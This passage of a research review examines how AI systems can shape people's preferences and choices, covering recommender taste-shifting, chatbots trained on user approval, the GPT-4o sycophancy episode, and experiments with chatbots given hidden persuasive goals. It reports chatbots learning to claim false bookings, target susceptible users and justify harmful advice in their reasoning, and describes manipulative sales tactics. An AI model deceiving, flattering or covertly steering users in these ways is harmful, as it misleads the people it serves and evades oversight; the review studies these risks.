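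The opposition in this model also waits its turn, whereas real campaigns compete for the same voters at the same time. *Polarized extremes and the confused centre* (Levy and colleagues, 2021) examines that case, with voters who understand each campaign separately but overlook the connections between them. Competition between targeted campaigns then moves different groups in different directions and increases polarization at the extremes. This is nearly the opposite of Kunievsky's result for expensive persuasion, and it arises because voters overlook those connections, a mistake his model doesn't include.

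We also can't tell from Kunievsky's model how much voters lose, because it assigns them no payoffs. The elite might be selfish, or it might be seeking support for policies that would benefit the public. He notes that polarization can lead to political violence and weaken a society's capacity to solve shared problems, but he leaves these harms out of the calculation. Even a well-meaning elite could do harm if it kept the public divided to preserve flexibility and ignored the effects on everyone else.

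## How systems trained on clicks or approval can learn to change what people want

The platforms and elites in these models influence people on purpose. A machine-learning system can learn to influence people even when its designers have asked only for more clicks or better ratings. Training makes a system more likely to repeat whatever raised its score. It can raise its score by serving people's existing tastes or by making their tastes easier to serve, and the score doesn't show which it did.

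### A recommender that looks two steps ahead

Suppose an app shows a viewer two videos, one after the other, and its recommender scores a point for every minute she watches. She likes cookery and would watch a cookery video for 6 minutes, but a video about a celebrity feud for 2. Watching one feud video would hook her, though, and she would then watch another for 12 minutes and a cookery video for 4. The table gives the minutes she would watch under each plan for the two videos, and the scores each plan would get if we judged both videos first by her original tastes and then by her altered ones.

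| Plan | Minutes watched | Judged by original tastes | Judged by altered tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery, then cookery | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Cookery, then feud | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Feud, then cookery | 6 | 8 | 16 |
| Feud, then feud | 14 | 4 | 24 |

A recommender that looks one step ahead shows the viewer a cookery video, which she would watch for 6 minutes, rather than a feud video, which she would watch for 2. Her tastes stay the same, so it shows cookery again, for a total of 12 minutes. A recommender that looks two steps ahead shows two feuds, because the first changes her tastes enough that she watches the second for 12 minutes, for a total of 14. Judged by her original tastes, the two feuds are worth only 4 minutes to her, a third of the value of two cookery videos.

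In a longer session, the recommender would take that loss once and get the gain many times. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for a person who has two possible sets of tastes and can't go back after switching. A system that looks far enough ahead will always change her tastes if its average long-run score is higher afterwards.

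Making every recommender short-sighted would not solve the problem, because some harmful influence increases viewing immediately. Suppose a misleading headline holds the viewer for 8 minutes but makes her trust the app less, so she watches the next video for only 3. A one-step recommender would show the headline, while a two-step recommender would avoid it because the total of 11 minutes is less than the 12 she would watch otherwise. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

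### Simulated users whose tastes moved

Researchers studied this problem in recommenders before chatbots became popular. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) pointed out that a recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can score better by changing its users. It also warned that a change in the training method could expose an incentive that previously had no effect. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a standard algorithm learned to make recommendations that changed simulated users' tastes. The algorithm used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and comes to favour those that earn more total reward.

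In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured how far simulated users' tastes moved under different recommenders. One recommender learned to maximise immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. The researchers represented tastes as directions on a circle and gave users similar tastes at the start. Users whose tastes lay in two other parts of the circle chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage. Users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy.

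| | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term, with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Fit to users' original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Fit to tastes formed under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got more engagement than the short-sighted one but served users' original tastes much worse. The short-sighted one also changed their tastes, though less. Carroll and colleagues then penalised the long-term recommender for departing from two baselines, users' original tastes and the tastes they would have formed if the app had shown them random items. This worked well by both measures. They call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30%, and the penalised recommender got less engagement than even the short-sighted one, so a company that sells advertising would have a strong reason not to use it.

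A real platform can't observe tastes directly, so it would have to infer them from past clicks. When the researchers did this, their estimates still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but they overstated how well the unpenalised one fit users' original tastes, giving 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. The penalty also discourages changes that people would welcome, such as acquiring a taste for opera. The researchers deliberately built a simulation in which recommenders gain by changing tastes, so their results can't show how often that is true of real apps.

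### Chatbots that learned whom to mislead

Developers often train chatbots on approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what could happen if the approval came from the users themselves. They had other language models play the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, they trained it toward conversations that earned a thumbs-up and away from those that earned a thumbs-down.

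Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that it had booked their trip, because users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions. When users were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them did it.

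In one experiment, users asked a therapy chatbot about urges such as drug use. Only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging the urge, and the rest rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from their backgrounds and encouraged only them. After training, it scored about the same as before on tests for flattery and toxic language, because those tests rarely contained the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

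Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the chatbot's test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up to 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

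Inspecting the chatbot's written reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either, because the chatbot almost always justified the harmful advice there as good for the user. The researchers found similar increases in harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including a model about three times the size of the Llama model.

No real people took part, and the researchers chose settings in which bad advice could earn approval. They admit that one setting, about trying something harmful, was unrealistic because users who tried it had a good experience afterwards. The experiments are also better evidence about deception and encouragement than about preference change, since a traveller who believes a false booking confirmation still wants the same trip.

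### Which tastes should the system serve?

A system rewarded for satisfying people's real preferences, instead of for collecting clicks or thumbs-up ratings, may still be able to change those preferences. If it can, someone has to decide which ones count. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight possible rules for deciding this and find problems with all of them.

One rule is to judge each moment by the person's tastes at that moment. In the video example, this means counting minutes watched, so it favours two feuds. A second rule is to judge everything by the tastes she ends up with. This favours the feuds more strongly, by 24 to 12, because she would still have her original tastes after two cookery videos. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF comes closest to this second rule, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

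Judging by people's original tastes would keep the viewer watching cookery, but it can also trap people in the preferences they started with. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the current preferences of Charlie, who approves of his unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

A system that follows this rule can also change people's tastes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he became.

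A designer could instead forbid the system from changing how a person's tastes would develop without it, but that would rule out much of what a good teacher or therapist does. Choosing one set of preferences as correct gives the designer the same power as choosing a welfare standard. Carroll and colleagues propose allowing influence only if the person would prefer the result to having no system at all, judged by her tastes both before and after the change. This rule protects people well but often leaves the system no permitted action.

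Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who at first counts each conspiracy video as a loss of 100 and, once converted, counts it as a gain of 100. A system that serves whatever tastes he has at the time will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Their proposal would show him none of the videos. Yet the same numbers could describe a man who hates running until he takes it up, and many of us would be glad if someone had pushed him. We can't tell from the numbers alone which change is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues hope for systems that make acceptable trade-offs, as people manage to do when they help friends whose goals are changing.

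### What has happened in deployed chatbots

Companies have since trained chatbots on the approval of real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a live test at Meta, whose chatbot lets users put a heart on a message. They do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in how much weight training had given to hearts.

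The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% when training gave them a small weight and by 28% when it gave them a larger one. If the starting rate was close to one in a thousand, the larger increase means about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. The chatbot's tone became more "positive and bubbly", and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When training put too much weight on hearts, the chatbot began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often gave hearts when saying goodbye.

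OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because automated tests looked good and trial users liked it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

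In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for flattery to its release process and promised to block releases that fail them, even when user trials look good. We can't tell how much of the flattery came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Its early assessment is that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

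Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a reward can have this effect. Suppose a user's question contains a mistake, and before training the model agrees with the mistake a share p of the time. If training pushes only gently toward higher rewards, the change in that share is roughly

β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

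where β measures how hard training pushes. If p is 20% and β times the gap in rewards is 0.25, agreement rises by about 4 percentage points. If the model never agrees with mistakes to begin with, p is zero and the reward has nothing to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake over answers that correct it. For each of many questions containing a mistake, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made flattery more common on those questions and less common on the rest. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a user's mistake. They have not tested this penalty in a full training run, and it requires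 a reliable way to detect agreement, which can be hard to spot when an answer only hints at it.

They also suspect that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer, as with thumb and heart buttons. Experiments support the idea that people reward flattery directed at them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did. They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. Those who got the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

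Ratings from everyday use show a similar bias, although they don't prove that training passes it on. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations carried a severe risk. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more favourable ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often with regret, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief. Ratings therefore seem least useful for catching harm that the user hasn't noticed.

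However, when Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's own reward models to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each risky prompt, the share of harmful answers changed little. That model had learned to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Bias in users' ratings therefore need not dominate a reward model, though this one did little to correct it.

Evidence from deployed systems confirms that training on approval can make a chatbot more pleasing and less helpful, and strongly suggests that it can make one flattering. Only simulations have shown systems learning to change users' lasting tastes to get a higher score, or to single out a small group of susceptible users. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) likewise describes the evidence on the deeper forms of commercial influence, including long-term preference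 shaping, as "fragmentary feasibility demonstrations".

Observing a product's behaviour can't show whether the system learned it, because designers may have written it in deliberately. This is true of the emotional appeals that delay goodbyes in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). A direct test would randomly assign people to systems trained for immediate or long-term engagement, follow them for months, and measure what they choose both inside and outside the app. Meta's experiment used random assignment but counted heart reactions instead of measuring these choices.

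## Controlled experiments on shopping, money and health choices

To measure how much a chatbot can influence people, researchers can write an unwanted aim into its instructions, randomly assign who talks to it, and compare what people choose. This lets them study the effects of such an aim without waiting for training to produce it.

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 528 people in the UK talked to a shopping assistant built on GPT-4 about two novels by Haruki Murakami. The researchers instructed the assistant to favour *Norwegian Wood* with some participants and *Kafka on the Shore* with the others, stressing the favoured book's strengths and playing down its weaknesses without lying. They estimate that 36% of participants would have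 chosen the other book if the assistant had been instructed to favour it.

One reader mentioned liking fantasy and crime. The assistant, which was promoting *Norwegian Wood*, conceded that a fantasy fan might prefer *Kafka on the Shore*, in which cats talk and fish rain from the sky, but presented the more realistic *Norwegian Wood* as a refreshing change. Nobody in this experiment bought or received a book, though, and a choice between two novels by the same author may be easy to influence.

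### A larger test with a real catalogue

The experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, by Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro, came closer to real shopping. The participants were 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks. Each picked one title from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle books, with an average price of $7.40, and expected to receive it. The system randomly chose a fifth of the books it showed and treated them as sponsored.

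Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One of the chatbot's four versions put the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. The other three were instructed to persuade people to take the sponsored book. One of these three also came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and another was also told to hide what it was doing.

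| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change after debriefing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
| Same, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
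| Told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 |

People who ignored sponsorship would still pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Participants using the search page did so only slightly more often, and moving the same placement into a chat added little. Instructing the models to persuade accounted for most of the increase, raising the share to 61.2%, and the five models were about equally persuasive. Participants had little other information about the books, since Salvi and colleagues had asked them not to look the books up elsewhere.

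### How the chatbots sold the books

The researchers then compared how the persuasive chatbots described sponsored books and their rivals. The chatbots used superlatives or emotional language for nearly every sponsored book but almost no rivals. They were 65 percentage points more likely to tie a sponsored book to the reader's tastes than a rival book, and 33 points more likely to cite its popularity. Outright false claims, such as an inflated rating, were rare.

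They also disparaged the other books. Discouraging caveats were 55 points more common for rivals than for sponsored books, and flat, perfunctory descriptions were 42 points more common. These two tactics best predicted whether readers chose a sponsored book. With other tactics held equal, a reader was about 21 points more likely to choose one if the chatbot attached caveats to every rival and to no sponsored book than if it treated them alike. The corresponding figures were 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for appeals to personal taste. Superlatives were so common that the researchers had almost nothing to compare them with.

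These figures fit what we would expect when a shopper relies on one adviser for everything she knows about five books. They don't prove that the caveats changed anyone's mind, because the models chose their own tactics as each conversation developed. Much of what the models did was selective emphasis, the borderline case that Jones and Bergen raised. A shopper can discount gushing praise more easily than she can notice that the chatbot has given a good book only one dull sentence.

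When instructed to conceal their steering, the chatbots used these tactics less. The gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, and appeals to personal taste fell by about half. The amount by which sponsored choices exceeded the 20% expected by chance also fell by about half. A company that wants to hide its steering may therefore lose some sales, at least with these models. It would still keep many, since readers given the concealed version chose sponsored books at twice the chance rate.

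### Noticing the steering, and what labels do

Participants were asked whether they had noticed any bias, and those who had then named the books they thought the system favoured. The detection score is the share of named books that were sponsored, or zero for anyone who reported no bias. Scores were low mostly because people reported no bias. Among those who reported bias in the persuasive chatbot, 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

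Even the 22% figure for people who reported bias may overstate how many noticed it. Nearly 12% of people using the search page also reported bias, and their guesses about which books it favoured were close to chance.

In the Murakami experiment, 61% of participants realised that the assistant was steering them. They had better reason to suspect it, because Werner and colleagues had told them that the assistant served a hypothetical seller who preferred to sell some books over others. They also had only two books to compare. The steering still worked on people who noticed it, though somewhat less strongly. In a smaller study by Tang and colleagues (2025), summarised in *LLMAdBench* (2026), the 179 participants often failed to recognise personalised ads inside chatbot answers and sometimes preferred the answers that didn't disclose them.

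If people don't notice steering, an obvious remedy is to tell them. In the eBook experiment, the warning and labels lowered the share choosing sponsored books from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The true effect could be anything from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4, so the result doesn't rule out a useful effect. But most of the influence remained, since participants using the labelled chatbot still chose sponsored books about twice as often as those using the neutral one. The comparison between the labelled and unlabelled versions is slightly weakened because Salvi and colleagues tested the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, rather than assigning participants to them at random. However, they recruited both groups in the same way, and there is no obvious reason why the month should matter.

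Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels without connecting them to what the chatbot was saying. Some chatbots also presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Labelled advertising is also harder to avoid in a conversation. A shopper on a search page can skip a labelled advert and read the ordinary results, but in the chat, the model that praised the labelled book also wrote the lukewarm, unlabelled descriptions of the other four.

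Only 40% of the people who received the warning and saw the labels reported any bias. Some of the rest may not have counted promotion as bias when the company openly admits to it, in which case the 40% figure understates how many people knew about the promotion.

### Did the steered buyers lose anything?

Choosing the sponsored books at random gives a clean measure of steering, because they were on average no better or worse than the others. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how much readers lost. All five books in a list were selected for their resemblance to what the reader had asked for, so missing a first choice among them might do little harm. A real seller would choose what to promote, and the effect on readers would depend on whether it pushed the books that suit each reader best or the ones with the highest margins.

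Salvi and colleagues tested whether people valued the book they had picked by offering them $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear differences between versions. The researchers conclude that the chatbots produced real conviction, since people talked into a book they didn't want would have taken the cash. This is weak evidence. Even on the search page, two-thirds of people preferred a dollar to a book that typically cost about seven times as much, so the choice may mostly have depended on whether they wanted a book that day. The offer also didn't test whether they would have preferred a different book.

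After learning about the experiment and which books were sponsored, participants could change their minds. In the three persuasive versions, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 points. Because few people had kept the book, this was a larger proportion of those who had. Of the roughly 150 who kept it after talking to the basic persuasive chatbot, 26, or about one in six, now took the dollar, while 5 people switched the other way. By the standard of informed judgement, most readers stood by their choice, but a noticeable minority did not. Salvi and colleagues attribute the change to resentment at being manipulated. If they are right, these readers objected to how the chatbot had treated them and may have thought no worse of the book itself.

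An experiment can get closer to measuring harm if some options are plainly worse. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people problems with one good answer and three bad ones. Some participants read a customer's needs and budget and helped choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication or an online clothes shop. One bad option had signs of a scam, such as a low price, few reviews and availability only by pre-order. Another was over budget and had features the customer didn't need. The third was cheap at first but had subscription fees that would eventually exceed the budget. Other participants faced emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend, and their bad options were unhealthy ways of coping.

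Participants rated the options, talked to one of three assistants built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The neutral assistant was instructed to serve the user. The manipulative assistant was told it would earn 100 points for moving the user to a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other two, and none for the good one. The third assistant had the same goal as the manipulative one, plus a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

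| | Shopping: moved to a bad option | Shopping: moved toward the good option | Emotional: moved to a bad option | Emotional: moved toward the good option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral assistant | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative assistant | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative, with strategies | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for shopping, 62.3% for the manipulative assistant and 35.8% for the neutral one, which would narrow the gap from 33 points to about 27, still a large difference. Even with the neutral assistant, shoppers were about as likely to move to a bad option as toward the good one. Some of the moves to a bad option started from another bad option, so not all of them made the decision worse.

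This is the best evidence among these studies that a hidden aim can lead people to choose badly. A bad choice here is one poorly suited to the needs that Sabour and colleagues gave an imaginary customer. Those needs stay fixed, which avoids the problem of changing tastes. But participants were choosing products without brand names for this imaginary customer, and people spending their own money might be more careful about a tracker with no reviews.

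### Investments, supplements and public policy

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues is much larger, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. It tested Gemini 3 Pro in three domains. In finance, people divided a hypothetical $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between two fictional funds, one steady and one risky. In health, they compared two fictional supplements, one that worked better and one with fewer or better-known side effects. In public policy, they gave their views on a national issue, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments.

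Each chatbot had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund. One version was told to pursue it using particular manipulative techniques. The other was not, and was also told not to invent information or deceive anyone. The control group read cards that favoured one side. The table shows the share of people who switched to the side the chatbot or cards promoted, among those who began on the opposite side. The odds ratios in brackets compare each chatbot with the cards.

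| | One-sided cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Health | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |

An odds ratio can make an effect look bigger than it is. In finance, 327 people crossed over after talking to the chatbot instructed to manipulate and 175 did not, so the odds were about 1.87. With the cards, 153 crossed over and 282 did not, so the odds were about 0.54. The odds ratio is 3.44, but people who talked to the chatbot were only about 1.9 times as likely to cross over (65% against 35%).

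Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the chatbot was most effective in finance and least effective in health. This ranking is relative to the cards, and the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. In absolute terms, more people crossed over in health than in policy when the chatbot was instructed to manipulate. Without those instructions, the health chatbot was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences, and participants rated it as repetitive and not very knowledgeable. The researchers suggest that safety training on health topics may have made the model stiff.

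People's stated opinions changed more than what they did with their money. In the policy study, 34% of people who read the cards agreed to sign a petition, compared with 39% and 40% of those who talked to the two chatbots. The share of people who donated from a $3 bonus rose from 12% to about 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the health study, about one in ten people in each group gave up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement.

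Finance was the exception, with 52% of the card readers staking some of a $1 bonus on their investment plan, compared with 60% and 62% in the two chatbot groups. But participants were betting on whatever mix of funds they had chosen. Discussing a plan with the chatbot may have made people more confident in it, including those who had resisted the chatbot's advice.

Indian participants' results also differed from those of British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and policy, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their initial view, but more likely to sign, donate or pay.

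### Hidden goals and manipulative techniques

Both studies tried to separate the effect of a hidden goal from the effect of manipulative techniques. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, giving the assistant a list of strategies made no visible difference to people's decisions, but it may have made the hidden motive easier to notice. In shopping, 29% of people who used the assistant with the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13% of those who used the manipulative assistant without it. Each group had only about 40 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the strategies.

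Akbulut and colleagues counted eight kinds of manipulative cue in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and blaming an out-group. The chatbot used at least one cue in 30.3% of its messages when instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was not. However, it changed people's minds at about the same rate in both conditions.

Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to end with people moving less toward the chatbot's side, while those that maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information tended to end with people moving more. Fear might put people off, or the chatbot may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting. The counts of these cues are approximate. Another language model made them, and it agreed with experts on clear cases but with ordinary raters only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones.

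The instruction to manipulate did make a difference in health, where the share of people who crossed over rose from 41% to 55%, and in finance, where the share whose existing preference grew much stronger rose from 42% to 49%. The researchers counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations, so we don't know which techniques were responsible. A chatbot with a hidden goal can influence people with ordinary arguments, so a company could reduce the manipulative cues in its chatbot's messages without losing most of the chatbot's influence.

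### Advice without a hidden goal

Talking to a chatbot doesn't always move people toward a particular choice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) offered people a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The chatbot had no instructions to favour giving or keeping the money.

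People rated the chatbot as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations. But they gave £26 on average after talking to it, compared with £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. An effect of a few pounds is still possible, but the results suggest that people can find a chatbot convincing without acting differently.

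The chatbot's recommendations help to explain this. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. In real conversations, the amounts it suggested averaged about £37, almost the same as the human advisers suggested. It had adapted to the person it was talking to, whereas a chatbot with a hidden goal would have kept pursuing that goal.

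In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied a wider range of choices. Their 1,500 participants did tasks such as investing, sharing money and forecasting stock prices. They said which way they were leaning, and then some of them talked to a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had chatted than if they had not. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected such advice to push people further apart. The chat also made people somewhat more accurate on tasks with a right answer.

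A version told to flatter more brought people together less, but it did not push them apart. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery makes people surer they were right in a quarrel, but they compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no chatbot. The two findings can both be true, because a biased adviser can be worse than a frank one and still better than none if it mentions something the person had overlooked.

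### What the experiments can show about exploiting biases

None of the steering experiments isolates the effect of a particular bias. To show that a chatbot gains from anchoring, for example, researchers could randomize whether it mentions a $30 water bottle before the $9 one and keep everything else the same. In the eBook experiment the models chose their own tactics, and the other three experiments assigned whole sets of instructions. The four experiments show that a chatbot with a hidden goal can change what people choose, but not how much of that change came from exploiting a weakness and how much from arguments that would have persuaded a careful person.

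Small stakes make this harder to judge. The eBook readers earned $2 for about 11 minutes' work. Someone paid that little may reasonably follow a helpful-sounding assistant rather than spend effort checking its advice, but might check much more carefully before choosing a pension.

Because the products were invented, participants also lacked some of their usual defences, such as remembering a bad experience with a fund or asking a friend about a supplement. The experiments may therefore exaggerate what a chatbot could do in a real shop. They may also understate it, because each participant had only one session and the eBook chatbots promoted random titles without a record of past purchases. Salvi and colleagues think a real advertiser could do better by matching what it promotes to each reader.

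Some biases, such as present bias, take longer to cause harm than any of these experiments lasted. Sabour and colleagues' cheap subscription might have appealed to present bias, but no participant ever received a bill.

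## Controlled experiments on political opinions, votes and actions

Experiments on chatbots' political influence have involved far more people than those on shopping. Their size lets researchers vary one technique at a time, which the consumer experiments rarely did. But the political experiments don't directly show whether people ended up worse off, because a political opinion can't be a bad choice in the way that a purchase such as a fitness tracker can.

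Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions, balanced between left and right. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They report the differences as percentage points, but a 10-point effect means average agreement was 10 points higher than in the control group, say 55 instead of 45, not that one person in ten changed sides.

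A conversation persuaded people more than a written message did. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.9 points more. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The table shows how much several changes to the chatbots added to their effect, in points on the 100-point scale.

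| Change | Effect before | Added by the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| The same, leading commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the chatbot to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Giving the chatbot personal information | 8.5 | 0.4 |

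Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in computing power adds only about 1.6 points. The newer version of GPT-4o beat the older one by more than the 3.2 points expected from a hundredfold increase, although the two were probably the same size and differed only in the later training OpenAI gave them. A company could therefore make its chatbot noticeably more persuasive, perhaps unintentionally, without building a bigger model.

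To make chatbots more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues also built a reward model that predicted how far each reply would move a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small Llama model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Anyone with modest resources could do the same and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. Training the open models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations barely increased their persuasiveness.

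Personalisation mattered least, which surprised many people. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica had been widely publicised for claiming that it targeted individual voters in 2016, and early studies of AI disagreed about whether such targeting worked. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, found that political ads tailored to a reader's personality had an advantage. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no clear advantage for GPT-4 messages that drew on personal data. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither personalised nor interactive messages were clearly better than a generic one. The extra 0.4 points from personalisation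 is about a twentieth of the effect of an ordinary chat, so a smaller study could easily miss it.

This result doesn't establish what a large platform could do. The chatbots had a person's initial view, their reasons for it and at most nine other facts, such as age and party. A company with years of someone's messages would know much more. Even the "unpersonalised" chatbots could respond to whatever a participant typed, so the comparison measures only what extra data adds to a conversation already partly tailored.

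### Facts, true and false

In each conversation, the chatbot received one of eight instructions at random. Telling it to present facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the bare instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on open questions and shared experiences. Both may still work well when people use them, since a listener may not believe that a chatbot has experiences to share.

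Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all the chatbot versions they tested, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. These figures don't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because a reply with more claims is usually longer and may sound more expert.

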